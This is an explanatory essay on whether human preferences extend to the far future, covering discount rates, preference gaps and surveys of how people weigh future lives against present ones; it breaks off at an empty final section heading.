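# Do people's wants extend to the far future? The evidence, and how to model human preferences in its light

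## What it means for a want to extend to the far future

People have preferences about their health, families, work and country, but whether they also have preferences about the far future is an open question in economics, psychology and moral philosophy. The far future here means the time after everyone now alive, and everyone they will personally know, has died, which starts roughly 150 years from now. The question matters for longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority of our time. It also matters for value learning, in which a machine infers what a person values from their words and behavior so that it can act on those values, and for aggregation, which combines many people's preferences into one ranking or decision. Anyone who attempts either has to decide how to represent a person's preferences about the year 2600, even if they decide to leave them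 blank.

Marta lives near a river and wants it to be clean. If we ask how she wants the river to be in 50 years, she will probably say "clean" right away, since her grandchildren may swim in it. If we ask about 500 years, she may give the same answer more slowly, and it isn't obvious whether she already wanted this or is extending a pattern because she was asked. In 50,000 years the river may have moved or dried up, and the people in the valley may want things from a river that Marta can't guess. She might still say "clean", or she might find the question silly.

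Marta's answers mix together four separate facts about her want. One is its reach, which is how far into the future she still prefers some outcomes to others. If she ranks a clean river in 2500 above a dirty one, all else equal, her want reaches 2500, even if the preference is faint. Another is its strength, which is how much she would give up for it. A want of any reach can be strong or weak. An angler might give a month's pay for clean water this summer and care nothing about the next century, while his neighbour might give at most ten dollars towards keeping the river clean for ever.

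Scope sensitivity is how much a person's valuation changes with the size of what is at stake. Marta's valuation is sensitive to scope if she would pay more for ten clean rivers than for one, or for a thousand clean years than for a hundred. If her want is satiable, a modest amount nearly meets it, and one clean river within walking distance may be enough. If it is linear, she values each additional river as much as the last. Far-future outcomes tend to be enormous as well as distant, so a person whose wants are satiable but extend far into the future can respond to the offer of a vast future much like a person whose wants stop early.

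How far a want extends also depends on whom or what it concerns. If Marta wants the river clean for her grandchildren, the want ends with them, or fades as her descendants become strangers to her. By definition, nobody she will ever know lives in the far future, so a want that extends that far must be about something more general, such as humanity, whoever lives in the valley, or the river itself.

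### Wants, choices and rankings of outcomes

A stated want is what a person says they want, unprompted or when asked, such as "I want the river to be clean." A revealed preference is a ranking that an observer infers from someone's choices. In the simplest version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), X counts as at least as good as Y for Marta if she picks X from some set of options that includes Y. An outcome preference is a ranking of whole states of the world, including parts the person will never see.

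The stated want is far from a preference between outcomes, because a preference compares two items and "clean river" is only one, loosely specified. Suppose the valley has two possible histories, and the river runs clear until 2150 in both. In one it stays clear for another thousand years, while in the other a mine upstream kills it in 2151 and it never recovers. On any ordinary reading, Marta's want is satisfied in both histories on every day of her life, so we can't tell from it which she prefers. She may well rank them once somebody describes them to her (most people would presumably pick the first), but her ranking would be new information that nobody could have inferred from the original want.

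Logicians disagree about what a want like this is based on. Some derive it from rankings of complete possible worlds, which would require Marta to have some attitude to every later century. Others, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, find it more realistic to use smaller alternatives that cover only the aspects a person is considering. On this second view, it is unremarkable for someone to have firm wants about the river and none about the year 2500.

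What people do is also hard to interpret when the want concerns the far future. Nobody offers Marta a choice between possible states of the river in 2500. People do seem to have preferences between outcomes they can't choose, such as which lottery prize they win. One way to learn those preferences is to ask, but that means relying on stated wants again. When a real choice does affect the far future, it depends on both what a person wants and what she believes. If Marta gives nothing to a trust that promises to guard the river for 500 years, she may not care what happens to the river that far ahead, or she may expect the trust to fold within thirty years.

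A real survey about rivers shows how much a sincere answer can leave open. In *Estimating discount rates for environmental quality from utility-based choice experiments*, Viscusi, Huber and Bell (2008) analysed the choices of 2,914 Americans between policies for cleaner lakes and rivers. The policies differed in how much they improved the water, what they cost ($100 to $400 a year) and whether they started now or in two, four or six years. Every improvement lasted five years and then lapsed. The researchers point out that, with such short delays, the answers shouldn't reflect how people weigh effects after their own deaths. People who had visited a lake or river in the past year valued clean water more, and discounted delayed improvements less, than people who hadn't. We would expect this if people want clean water partly for their own swimming and fishing, though people who love rivers for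 their own sake presumably visit them too. Respondents could have answered every question honestly whether they cared passionately about the river in 2500 or had no view of it.

### Indifference and the preference gap

Suppose somebody does describe two far-future rivers to Marta, and she says she can't choose. In A, the river of 2500 runs clear between stone embankments, with a town on both sides. In B, it is browner and winds through woods where nobody lives. She may be indifferent, which means she ranks A and B exactly equal. Or she may have a preference gap, which means she doesn't rank them at all. Much of economics and decision theory rules out such gaps by assuming completeness, the condition that a person considers at least one of any two options to be at least as good as the other.

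We can tell the two cases apart by improving A slightly, say by giving the town one more bathing place, to get A+. Marta agrees that A+ is better than A. If she ranked A and B equal, she must now prefer A+ to B. If she still can't choose between A+ and B, she never ranked A and B equal. Philosophers call this the small improvement argument. In the best-known example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* takes from Joseph Raz, a person can't choose between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, and still can't when the legal career is made slightly better. Leonard Savage had already hinted at the idea for preferences in 1954.

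The improvement in the test has to be large enough to notice. Nobody can taste one extra grain of sugar in a cup of coffee, so a person who doesn't respond to the grain may have no gap at all. The middle step can also fail. If Marta doesn't care whether the town of 2500 has another bathing place, then A+ is no better than A to her, and the test shows the more basic fact that her want doesn't extend that far, at least for bathing places.

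Some philosophers accept the pattern but dispute what it proves. Marta may have a ranking but lack the knowledge to find it. Or "better" may be vague, as "bald" is, so that it is neither true nor false that A is better than B. Ruth Chang argues that two things can also be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, and gives the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo as an example. The first explanation, ignorance, matters most for anyone studying real people, because it yields the prediction that people should become able to rank the options when they have more facts and more time to think.

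Gaps differ in whether and how they can close. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes gaps that can close in only one way, typically because the person already had a full ranking that reflection could uncover, from gaps that could close in several ways, with nothing yet determining which. Others never close because the person can't compare the options, such as the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda. Marta's trouble with A and B could be any of these. It could also be partial. The philosophers Hájek and Rabinowicz propose that incommensurability comes in degrees, from being totally flummoxed to leaning one way with some hesitation.

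If Marta is indifferent between A and B, a planner can choose between them based on a trivial saving without going against anything she wants. The planner can't claim this if she has a gap.

### Why a later benefit may count for less

Even a want that does reach the far future may weaken on the way. Economists model the weakening with a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which the weight of a benefit falls with delay. For a constant rate r and a delay of t years,

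weight = exp(−rt)

where exp(−rt) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −rt. Take a rate of 1 percent, so r = 0.01. A clean river in 50 years then has a weight of exp(−0.5), about 0.61 of the weight of a clean river now. At 500 years the weight is exp(−5), or roughly one part in 150. At 50,000 years it is exp(−500), which is a decimal point with 217 zeros after it before any other digit appears. The weight never quite reaches zero, so in the strict sense Marta's want would still have unlimited reach. She just wouldn't give a cent for the last 49,000 years of it.

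What a person's discount rate means depends on why she discounts. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) uses "time discounting" for caring less about a later consequence for any reason, and "time preference" only for wanting the same well-being sooner. Pure time preference, in this second sense, means giving a benefit less weight just because it comes later.

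People may also value a later benefit less because they doubt it will arrive. Marta may pay less for a clean-up that begins in six years because she suspects it will never begin, and Viscusi and colleagues acknowledge that a delay often signals this. If a project has a 1 percent chance each year of collapsing for good, its expected value falls almost as fast as it would under a 1 percent discount rate, even for somebody with no impatience.

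Another reason is that later people may be richer, so an extra dollar does less for them. *Discounting for Public Policy* (Greaves 2017) derives the standard formula for the discount rate on goods, r = δ + ηg, from a planner's wish to maximise total well-being. Here δ is the rate of pure time preference, g is the yearly growth in consumption per person, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer. The climate economist Nicholas Stern used a rate of 1.4 percent, of which 0.1 points reflect the risk of human extinction, the rest reflects growth, and none reflects pure time preference. At that rate, a dollar's worth of goods in 500 years counts for about a thousandth of a dollar's worth today, but Stern still gives full weight to the well-being of the person who receives it, provided that person exists. So a steep discount on goods is poor evidence that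 someone doesn't care about future people. A discount on clean rivers is even poorer evidence, because a richer society with few clean rivers left might value one more highly than Marta's neighbours do.

Kenneth Arrow defended a positive rate of pure time preference as a form of the partiality towards friends and family that common-sense morality allows. But such partiality needn't follow exp(−rt). Marta's concern might drop steeply over the generations she could meet and then level off, since someone living in 5,000 years is hardly more of a stranger to her than someone living in 500.

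People disagree about whether pure time preference is a mistake. Critics argue that the value of curing a headache doesn't depend on the calendar year. They also give the case of Sarah, who could live in this century or, slightly better off, in the next, with nobody else affected. A positive rate can rank the later life as the worse outcome, though it is better for her and worse for no one. Defenders answer that a zero rate would require too much sacrifice from the present generation for people who will be richer anyway. Greaves reports that, by one of Arrow's calculations, we would have to save over two thirds of our income with a zero rate. We can describe Marta's preferences, including any time preference she has, without settling this dispute, but it matters when we decide whether to act on her time preference.

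It would be a mistake to extrapolate from how people discount the next few years to how they value the far future. *Intertemporal Valuation of River Restoration* (Meyer, 2013) reports that Minnesota residents lose almost half the benefit of a river clean-up if it comes five years late. If the value halved every five years, a clean river in 2500 would be worth less than a trillionth of a trillionth of a clean river now. But the constant discount rate behind that calculation is a convenience. Paul Samuelson, who introduced the model that uses it in 1937, thought it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise anything of that form.

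### Three possible answers

One possible answer is that people have no far-future preferences. On this view, Marta's want extends only to some point within the lifetimes of people she knows, and she makes up whatever she says about 2500 when somebody asks. Some psychologists hold that people construct many of their preferences when questioned, even preferences between everyday goods. Frederick and colleagues think it plausible that people often lack well-formed plans for their own later consumption, let alone anyone else's.

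People may instead have far-future preferences that are weak or indefinite. If Marta's preferences are weak, she ranks a living river in 2500 above a poisoned one but drops the matter as soon as it requires a real sacrifice. If they are indefinite, she has that ranking and few others, so she can't choose between A and B, however little she would have to give up. Her preferences could also be both weak and indefinite.

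The remaining possibility is that people have strong far-future preferences that everyday speech does not show. People mostly talk about what is in doubt and what they can affect, which seldom includes the river in 2500. Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, an economist whom Frederick and colleagues quote, wrote in 1889 of wants "that never come to mind at all". He meant a person's own future wants, but the point also applies to wants about the far future. Marta might be appalled to learn that the valley will be dead from 2200 onwards, and might give up a good deal to prevent it, without ever having mentioned it. Her silence so far is equally compatible with her having no view.

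## What people say they hope for, and the kind of future society they favour

Marta is typical in saying nothing about the year 2500. Since the 1950s, researchers have asked large samples of people to say in their own words what they hope for, fear or find meaningful. Most people answer with something from their own lives. It is hard to find out how many mention later generations, because researchers rarely gave later generations a separate category when they sorted the answers.

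### Open questions about hopes and meaning

Around 1960, the psychologist Hadley Cantril ran one of the largest early surveys. His team interviewed 18,653 adults in 14 countries face to face about their personal wishes and hopes for the future. The World Database of Happiness' *Study Cantril (1965)* lists nine categories of answer: values and character, economic conditions, work, health, family, politics, social problems, the international situation, and contentment with things as they are. The social problems category included both hopes for a good life for "future generations" and hopes for social security. The database records how each kind of hope correlated with happiness, not how common it was. Even a count of the answers about social problems wouldn't separate concern for people in the far future from concern about social security.

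Cantril's interviewers also asked about people's hopes for their country, which could in principle extend much further into the future than personal hopes. The examples in the World Database of Happiness include honest government, national unity and a decent standard of living, none of which is tied to a date.

Later American polls produced much the same personal answers. Pew Research Center's *The Optimism Gap Grows* reports that at the end of 1996, Americans mostly hoped for and worried about financial stability, good health and a strong family life, as they had for decades. The pollsters also asked them to rate their lives in the future, meaning five years ahead.

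The best figures on what people say makes life meaningful come from *What Makes Life Meaningful?* (Silver, van Kessel and colleagues, 2021), a survey of 18,850 adults in 17 advanced economies. In most places the question was "What aspects of your life do you currently find meaningful, fulfilling or satisfying?" In the median place, 38 percent mentioned family, 25 percent work, 19 percent material well-being, 18 percent friends and community, and 17 percent health. Only 3 percent mentioned service or civic engagement, the category for people who said they wanted to make the world a better place. That share ranged from 1 percent in France, Germany, Greece and South Korea to 7 percent in the United States.

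The 38 percent probably includes some concern for later generations, because the coders counted "leaving a legacy" as an answer about family, along with "giving children a better future" unless the person clearly meant other people's children. But a legacy for one's own children needn't extend past the descendants one will meet. The question was also about the respondent's own life at present, so even someone with hopes for the 26th century would probably not have mentioned them.

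### What people want from AI

Two studies from 2026 suggest that most people answer questions about artificial intelligence with hopes and fears about their own lives, even though people often discuss whether the technology will transform society or destroy it.

The larger study is Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, invited its users to an interview in December 2025, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. Claude conducted the interviews and sorted the answers. To the question "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?", 18.8 percent mainly wanted to do better work, 13.7 percent wanted personal growth or better health, and 13.5 percent wanted help managing their lives. Another 9.4 percent wanted AI to solve large social problems such as poverty, disease or climate change.

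That 9.4 percent is the study's closest measure of how many people's hopes concern humanity, but it is imprecise. Each person got only one category, so somebody who mainly wanted fewer emails and also wanted an end to poverty counted only under work. The figure also includes many answers about society that grew out of an illness in the family. In one of Anthropic's examples, a Polish engineer hopes for a cure for a daughter's neural disorder. A cure would help strangers for centuries, but the parent wants it within the daughter's lifetime.

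The interviewer also asked how AI might develop in ways contrary to what people valued, and each person could raise several concerns. The most common was unreliable answers, at 26.7 percent, followed by jobs and the economy at 22.3 percent. Existential risk, which covers extinction and AI that nobody can control, was the least common of the 13 main concerns, at 6.7 percent. The respondents already used Claude and liked it enough to continue, so the shares are weak evidence about the general public. And people who fear extinction through AI may fear for themselves and their children, without thinking of later centuries.

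Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, studied answers from a much smaller group of 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries, who had written two to five sentences on how an AI language model should behave. Truthfulness came up in 49 percent of the answers. Helpfulness and friendliness came up in 23 percent, usefulness and politeness in 22 percent each, and safety in 21 percent. The safety category covered everything from age-appropriate content to threats to humanity. A few people wanted AI to protect or serve all humans, five cited Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, and eleven mentioned protecting the environment.

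The shares are rough, since two people who coded the same sample agreed only moderately. The answers averaged about 40 words, and the researchers treat them as "top of mind" preferences. When asked how a chatbot should behave, a person could write that it shouldn't make things up, even if they were deeply worried about where AI will lead in two hundred years.

### Judging imagined societies of 2050

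Researchers can ask people to imagine a distant society rather than wait for them to mention one. *Collective futures* (Bain, Hornsey and colleagues, 2013) reports eight studies, with 595 participants in total, that asked people to picture society in 2050 after a particular change. In the first study, the world had brought climate change under control. In the second, abortion laws were looser, in the third, marijuana was legal, and in each of the other five, a religious group had become more powerful.

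Participants then rated how this society would differ from today's in dysfunction, such as crime, poverty and disease, and in development, such as scientific progress and education. They also rated how warm, moral and competent people would be, and what they would value, such as tradition, equality, wealth and pleasure. Finally, participants reported their own current attitudes and intentions, such as whether they would act on climate change or vote for a Muslim politician.

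Expected "benevolence", which combines how warm and how moral participants thought people would be, was the only dimension that predicted their present attitudes consistently across the studies and independently of their other ratings. Suppose that two participants imagine a 2050 in which marijuana is legal. If one expects people to be more caring and honest than they are now, the other expects them to be colder, and they agree about everything else, then going by these results, the first is more likely to support legalisation today. If they differ only in how much crime or wealth they expect, we can't predict nearly as well which of them supports it.

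The economist Robin Hanson quotes more detail in a blog post, *What About The Future Matters?* People were somewhat more likely to support a change if they expected it to reduce crime, poverty and disease, but this effect disappeared once the researchers controlled for benevolence. Expected development was significant in only one of the eight studies. The studies found little evidence that expected changes in ambition, pleasure, wealth or freedom mattered.

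Hanson thinks most people hardly care about the distant future as a whole, and that when they do, they care about whether future people will be nice and barely at all about whether they will be poor, sick or free. He explains this by saying that people think about distant times in a "far mode", an abstract style of thought whose main function is to make a good impression on others. On this view, talking about a kinder future is an easy way to show support for kindness. He adds that future people will care about much besides benevolence and may regret our priorities. He also admits that the studies covered only eight changes, many of them religious, and that he isn't happy with their statistics.

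Several of Hanson's readers thought the categories overlapped, since honesty, for example, appears both as a moral trait and as a value. One reader asked whether people might expect a warm and moral society to have less crime and poverty anyway. Hanson replied that the researchers used regressions that separate correlated causes, but that only partly answers the question. If Marta wants fewer murders in 2050, and believes there will be fewer because people will be kinder, then her concern about murder will largely show up as concern about kindness. Controlling for kindness removes the route by which she expects murders to fall. So the finding that crime adds little to the prediction doesn't show that people are indifferent to future crime.

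The direction of causation is also uncertain. People may imagine a pleasant society because they already favour legal marijuana. The samples were small, at about 74 people per study. 2050 was only 37 years away in 2013, close enough for many participants to expect to live to see it.

The studies by Bain and colleagues show that people can form expectations about the character of a whole society, most of whose members they will never meet, and that these expectations correlate with what they support now. A want for people in general to be kind could extend much further into the future than a want for one's grandchildren to have somewhere to swim. The studies don't show whether it does, because Bain and colleagues asked about nothing later than 2050.

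### What people try to promote with their actions

Hanson later ran 24 polls of his own, which he describes in *Who Cares About The Future?* He listed 32 things a person might want to pass on and asked readers "what do you most try to promote/grow with your actions". He estimated a ranking from the 2,932 responses. Deep values came second, intellectual opinions third, moral norms fifth and priorities for inquiry sixth. Family was eighth, nation tenth and DNA eleventh.

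Hanson was struck by how far down the list he had to go to find anything that people could plausibly influence over the long term by their usual methods. People pass on DNA by having children, and they build families and nations that outlast them, but it is much less clear how arguing for an intellectual opinion over dinner affects anyone in 200 years. He infers that people mostly promote what they care about now, without much thought for whether it will last. This seems a little hasty, because some religions have passed on moral norms for longer than any state has survived, largely through ordinary people who taught their children. But if his respondents had been aiming at the far future, one would expect more of them to favour things they had a clear way to influence over that time.

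Hanson then asked directly how much weight people put, across all their choices, on what will happen after they die. The median of 531 answers was 3.3 percent. When he split the question in two, the median weight was 9.4 percent for effects on people's own children, nieces, nephews and grandchildren, and 1.2 percent for effects on everyone else. These add up to 10.6 percent, over three times the answer to the single question. Hanson expects answers about the larger category to be more accurate, and concludes that people care "a fair bit" about their young relatives after their own deaths and give anything else a weight of less than about 1 percent.

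Strictly speaking, these numbers don't support that conclusion. The respondents were people who follow Hanson online and chose to answer, and a commenter pointed out that nobody knew their age, country or income. The 2,932 responses also come to only about 120 per poll, and the same person could answer many of the polls. A more basic problem is that the question was about weight in choices, so someone who longs for a clean river in 2500 but thinks she can't affect it should truthfully answer "almost none". The median also tripled when the pollster mentioned grandchildren, so people probably didn't have a figure in mind before he asked.

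The gap between 9.4 and 1.2 percent is more believable than either figure alone because it fits the surveys in which family came first. If the gap holds more widely, much of people's concern about the time after their deaths is for relatives they know or expect to know, none of whom will be alive in the far future.

### How far ahead people can imagine

People may say little about distant centuries because they can't picture them. *Cognitive representations of the future* (Tonn, Hemrick and Conrad, 2006) describes an online survey that asked 572 people in 24 countries how many years ahead they thought of when they heard the word "future". The average was 15 years and the median was 10. It reports that respondents' ability to imagine the future went "dark" beyond 15 to 20 years.

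If this is typical, it affects how we should read the other surveys. When Cantril asked for hopes for "the future", many of his respondents may have taken that to mean the next ten years. If so, we can learn very little from their answers about what they wanted for later centuries, however honest and complete those answers were.

Tonn and Conrad (2007) give more detail from the same survey in *Thinking About the Future*. Respondents could imagine the next two to five years clearly, but the future became much less clear to them at around ten to twenty years. They thought most often about the near term but worried more about the middle and long term. When asked how actively humanity should plan for each of ten periods, from the next year to more than 1,000 years ahead, they favoured active planning for most periods out to over 100 years, including times they could hardly imagine.

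Saying that humanity should plan requires no sacrifice, and the sample was unusual. The researchers had emailed their contacts and asked them to pass the survey on. Three quarters of the respondents were American, and 45 percent had a postgraduate degree. Tonn and Conrad warn that we can't estimate the general population's views from such a sample. Less educated people might report an even shorter horizon, but that is only a guess.

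People can also have preferences about a period they can't picture. Marta can't picture her valley in 2500, but she may still prefer that nobody poisons it. She can't easily have a preference about details she has never imagined, such as whether the town builds embankments or lets trees grow on the banks. If most people's imagination fades after twenty years, we should expect any far-future preferences they have to be indefinite, with a few broad rankings and large preference gaps between them.

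In *Preferences for the long-term future [an abandoned research idea]*, an online post based on a 2019 application to a research programme, a writer known as MichaelA proposed to survey people's preferences among long-term futures described in some detail. The descriptions could summarise scenarios from books such as Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* and Hanson's *The Age of Em*. He thought the detail mattered because people recoil from futures that maximise one thing they say they value and remove everything else. People may also find it easier to criticise a scenario than to invent an ideal one. He wanted to survey large, representative samples from several countries and vary the wording, information and arguments to see how easily the preferences changed.

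The last part of the design is the most useful for our question. If Marta ranks one future above another however the researchers describe them, and keeps to that ranking after hearing arguments against it, we can reasonably say she has a preference, even if she didn't have it the day before. If her ranking flips when they change a few words, she probably had no preference and made one up on the spot. MichaelA worried that the real long-term future may be so unlike any scenario in the survey that preferences among the scenarios are irrelevant to it. He also worried that people's present preferences may rest on intuitions that make sense only in present conditions, in which case it isn't obvious that anyone should follow them.

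### What people leave out

Failing to mention something is poor evidence of not wanting it. In the survey by Silver and colleagues, only 4 percent of people in the median place mentioned a spouse or romantic partner, and fewer than 1 percent did in Taiwan. This doesn't show that most married people in Taiwan are indifferent to their spouses, and some presumably had them in mind when they said "family". Health came up in 48 percent of answers in Spain and 6 percent in Taiwan, but the Spanish are unlikely to value their health eight times as much. About a third of people in the median place, and 62 percent in South Korea, named only one topic, so the survey didn't record what else they cared about.

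People also leave out very large matters. In 1955 The Harvard Crimson reported on the sociologist Samuel Stouffer's poll of 6,500 Americans. Only 8 percent worried most about war and other world problems, and an overwhelming majority worried solely about personal ones. This was during the Cold War, and the other 92 percent presumably didn't want a nuclear war either. None of the 1,500 people whose answers Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed mentioned democracy, though some would surely also object to an AI that undermined it.

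People's first answers are also often incomplete. Many of the people Anthropic interviewed began by saying they wanted to be more productive, but when the interviewer asked what that would make possible, they talked about time with their families. Further questions might have led some of them to talk about their hopes for humanity, while others might have had nothing more to say.

The surveys count somewhat against the view that many people have strong preferences about the far future. If such preferences were common, we would expect at least a few percent of people to mention them unprompted, as a few percent do with nature or God. Nobody has counted such answers separately, but the nearest categories are small and consist largely of other things. The surveys are hardly any evidence against weak or indefinite preferences, which we would expect people to leave unmentioned.

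We can learn what people want for their health without relying on what they mention. Someone who never brings up health in an interview will still see a doctor about a lump. Few everyday choices reveal a want about the year 2500 in the same way, so researchers mostly have to raise the subject themselves, for instance by asking people to choose between saving lives now and saving lives later. They then can't be sure that people had any view before being asked.

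## How people weigh future lives against present ones

Researchers ask people to choose between a safety programme that will save one person this year and another that will save k people in T years, and look for the k at which the two seem equally good. A k of 1 means that a future life counts as much as a present one, while a k of 50 means that it counts for a fiftieth as much. Researchers can set T as high as they like, so they can ask about times that hardly anyone mentions when describing their own hopes.

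### Turning a trade-off into a discount rate

Economists convert k into the yearly rate at which the weight of a life would have to fall to produce it. At a constant rate r, a life saved in T years has a weight of exp(−rT). If k of those lives count as much as one life now, then k × exp(−rT) = 1, and so

r = ln(k)/T

where ln is the natural logarithm. Say Marta thinks that saving 1,000 people in 500 years is exactly as good as saving one person today. Since ln(1,000) is about 6.9, her rate is 6.9/500, or about 1.4 percent a year. If she holds out for 1,000,000 people, it is about 2.8 percent. The second k is a thousand times the first, but the rate only doubles.

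Either rate gives a life 500 years from now less than a thousandth of the weight of a life today. Preventing a disaster that would kill eight billion people at that time is worth as much as saving about eight million people today at a rate of 1.4 percent, and only about 8,000 at 2.8 percent.

The formula gives a rate for any k, even when a person's answer doesn't depend on the number of years. Marta might count every stranger born after her grandchildren's time as a tenth of a living person, so her k is always 10. The formula gives 1.2 percent a year if we ask her about 200 years and 0.2 percent if we ask about 1,000, even though she isn't discounting by the year. A rate that falls as the horizon lengthens can therefore reflect concern that drops once and then levels off.

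### Different questions, different rates

Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994), in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, asked 3,000 households to weigh lives saved now against lives saved in the future. They did so because regulatory agencies are often reluctant to put a dollar value on what their rules achieve, as the three economists wrote in an earlier paper, *Discounting Human Lives*. An agency that counts lives instead still has to decide how to compare a life saved in several decades with one saved now.

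The median respondent valued saving one person today as much as saving six people in 25 years or 45 people in 100 years. The formula gives an annual discount rate of 7.2 percent for the first answer and 3.8 percent for the second. At a constant 7.2 percent, the number would have reached 1,296 at 100 years. Instead, it rises from 6 to 45 between the 25th year and the 100th, or about 2.7 percent a year.

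Neither horizon quite reaches the far future, and the result for 500 years depends almost entirely on how we extend the curve. At a constant discount rate of 3.8 percent a year, one life now outweighs about 185 million lives in 500 years. If the rate stays at 2.7 percent after the first century, one life now outweighs about two million. If people discount no further after 100 years, it outweighs only 45.

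Cropper and colleagues also found that people thought it less important to save older people than younger ones, but didn't weight lives by the number of years each person had left.

Other economists had concluded from choices between life-saving programmes that the public heavily discounts future lives. Shane Frederick, who co-wrote the 2002 review of time discounting, suspected that the questions were responsible. For *Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference* (2003), he gave 401 respondents different versions of a survey. The implied discount rates varied widely with the version, and many versions showed no preference for present generations over future ones. He explains that a question can evoke or suppress considerations such as uncertainty. If Marta reads about a government programme that pays off in a century, she may think of all the governments that will come and go in the meantime.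 She is less likely to think of them if asked how bad a death in 2100 would be compared with a death today.

Frederick's results make it hard to claim that the public has a fixed discount rate for lives, because the measured rate changes with the wording of the question. People might weigh all lives equally and only appear to discount when a question reminds them that plans fail. They might discount, but hide it when the wording makes equal treatment look like the respectable answer. Or they might have no settled trade-off, and work one out from whatever the question brings to mind. The results don't settle which of these is true, but an agency that takes its rate from the median answer to one question is relying on the wording as much as on the public's views.

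Even if people's answers were stable, they would need interpreting. Frederick (2006), in *Valuing future life and future lives*, distinguishes discounting future lives for any reason from pure time preference. Someone who expects people in 2100 to have their own cures may conclude that today's programme would add little, and so choose to save lives now without counting anyone for less. He also separates how people discount their own later well-being from how they discount the well-being of others alive later, so a person's impatience about their own life isn't evidence about how they weigh strangers in 2100.

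### One life now against a million in 500 years

SoGive, an organisation that analyses charities, commissioned the research group Rethink Priorities to survey how much weight the public gives to people in the far future. Before writing the questions, a SoGive researcher talked to strangers in coffee shops, four of them at length. They struggled with abstract questions about the value of future lives, but felt able to say whether they would save one person now or several in 500 years. A hundred years felt closer to them than 500, because their grandchildren might still be alive, but 500 years felt no different from 5,000. Four conversations are weak evidence, but they fit the idea that concern for future people drops with distance in time and then levels off.

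The survey had 502 participants from the UK, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. It asked whether it is "morally better" to save one person today or one person who will exist 500 years from now, and repeated the question with 2, 1,000 and 1,000,000 future people. Participants could also say the two options were equally good.

When comparing one present life with one future life, 240 people favoured the present life and only 18 favoured the future one. The rest, about half, called them equally good, so many people again showed little sign of discounting when asked a simple question.

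SoGive then sorted people by their answers to all four questions. It classed 91 as present-focused because they would save one person today rather than 1,000 in 500 years and gave consistent answers to the smaller trade-offs. It classed 218 as future-focused because they preferred to save the 1,000 and also the million. The other 193 fell into intermediate groups or gave answers that SoGive couldn't make sense of.

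The future-focused group is more than twice as large, but the threshold for inclusion is low. Anyone with a discount rate below about 1.4 percent qualifies, including someone who values a future life at one five-hundredth of a present one. Of the 218, 81 had favoured the present life when choosing between one present and one future life. SoGive concludes that the sample leans towards the future if the test is valuing 1,000 future lives above one present life, but towards the present if the test is valuing future lives almost as much as present ones.

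Even so, the answers favour future people much more than a constant discount rate of 3.8 percent would predict. At that rate, everyone should have chosen one life today over a million in 500 years. The surveys differ in country, decade, sample and wording, so we can't say how much of the difference arises because concern for future people levels off over longer time spans.

Some of the people who answered "equally good" may have had a preference gap. SoGive called one group "totally even". If people in this group said that one present life was exactly as good as one future life, and also exactly as good as a million future lives, their answers can't all express indifference unless they thought the other 999,999 lives added nothing. This is the small improvement test from the two rivers example, with a very large improvement. The survey offered no way to say "I can't compare these."

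Participants also rated two statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The statement that future generations are equal in moral importance to people already alive averaged 4.63, and the statement that we should morally prioritise people in need now over those yet to be born averaged 5.02. Most people agreed with both. SoGive suspects that many were agreeing with anything that sounded reasonable, and advises caution with both averages. But the statements don't strictly conflict. A doctor can think all patients equally important and still treat the one in front of her first, especially if she expects later patients to have better doctors.

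Rethink Priorities put the same two statements to another 500 people, matched to the UK census for age, gender and ethnicity. They too agreed more strongly that present people come first. Across the two samples, 47 to 61 percent rated that statement higher, and 18 to 34 percent rated the equal-importance statement higher. People in the second sample who agreed more with equal importance also said they were more likely to give to charities working on climate change (a correlation of 0.23), but the correlation was almost as high for charities fighting global poverty (0.21). Agreement with equal importance may therefore reflect general generosity more than particular concern for later centuries.

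Older people favoured the present more. In the first survey, SoGive classed 35 percent of those aged 55 to 64 as present-focused, compared with 18 percent overall. The share was lower among those over 64 than among those aged 55 to 64, which doesn't fit the explanation that people lose interest in the future as their own deaths approach, though the age groups were small. Rethink Priorities found a weak correlation of 0.17 between age and agreement that present people come first, and no significant correlation between age and agreement that future people matter equally. It also asked how many lives one would have to improve 500 years from now for that to be better than improving 1,000 lives today. Older respondents were more likely to choose the present whatever the number. But among those who named a number, people over 35 were also more likely to answer 1,000 or less, and some wrote "1".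 Rethink Priorities couldn't tell whether they meant it or had misread the question.

### Doubt that the future lives would be saved

One reader of the SoGive survey objected that a charity offering to save 500 lives in 500 years for a small donation would be a scam. People might choose the present life because they expect that it would be saved and that the future lives would not.

We can put this doubt into the formula. Let p be the probability a respondent gives that the future lives will be saved, and w the moral weight of each of those lives. If the present programme is certain to work, the two programmes are equally good when k × p × w = 1. In Cropper and colleagues' study, the median respondent's k was 45 at 100 years. If they gave the distant programme a one in 45 chance of working, then w is 1 and they weren't discounting future people. If they gave it one in ten, each future life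 counts for 1/4.5 of a present life, and the discount rate on lives is 1.5 percent instead of 3.8. Over 500 years, a one in a thousand chance of success is enough to explain a k of 1,000, and that is a reasonable degree of doubt about a plan that has to last that long.

Frederick's survey addresses this objection most directly, because its versions differed in how much they brought uncertainty to mind. Many versions showed no preference for present generations, so doubt could account for much of the discounting in other surveys. The SoGive survey partly addresses the objection by asking which outcome is morally better and telling respondents to assume the lives have already been saved. But people don't always accept such assumptions, and the survey didn't ask whether they did. In reply to the objection, the SoGive researcher said he didn't know how much of the preference for present lives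 came from doubt and how much from moral views.

### Empathy with people in the future

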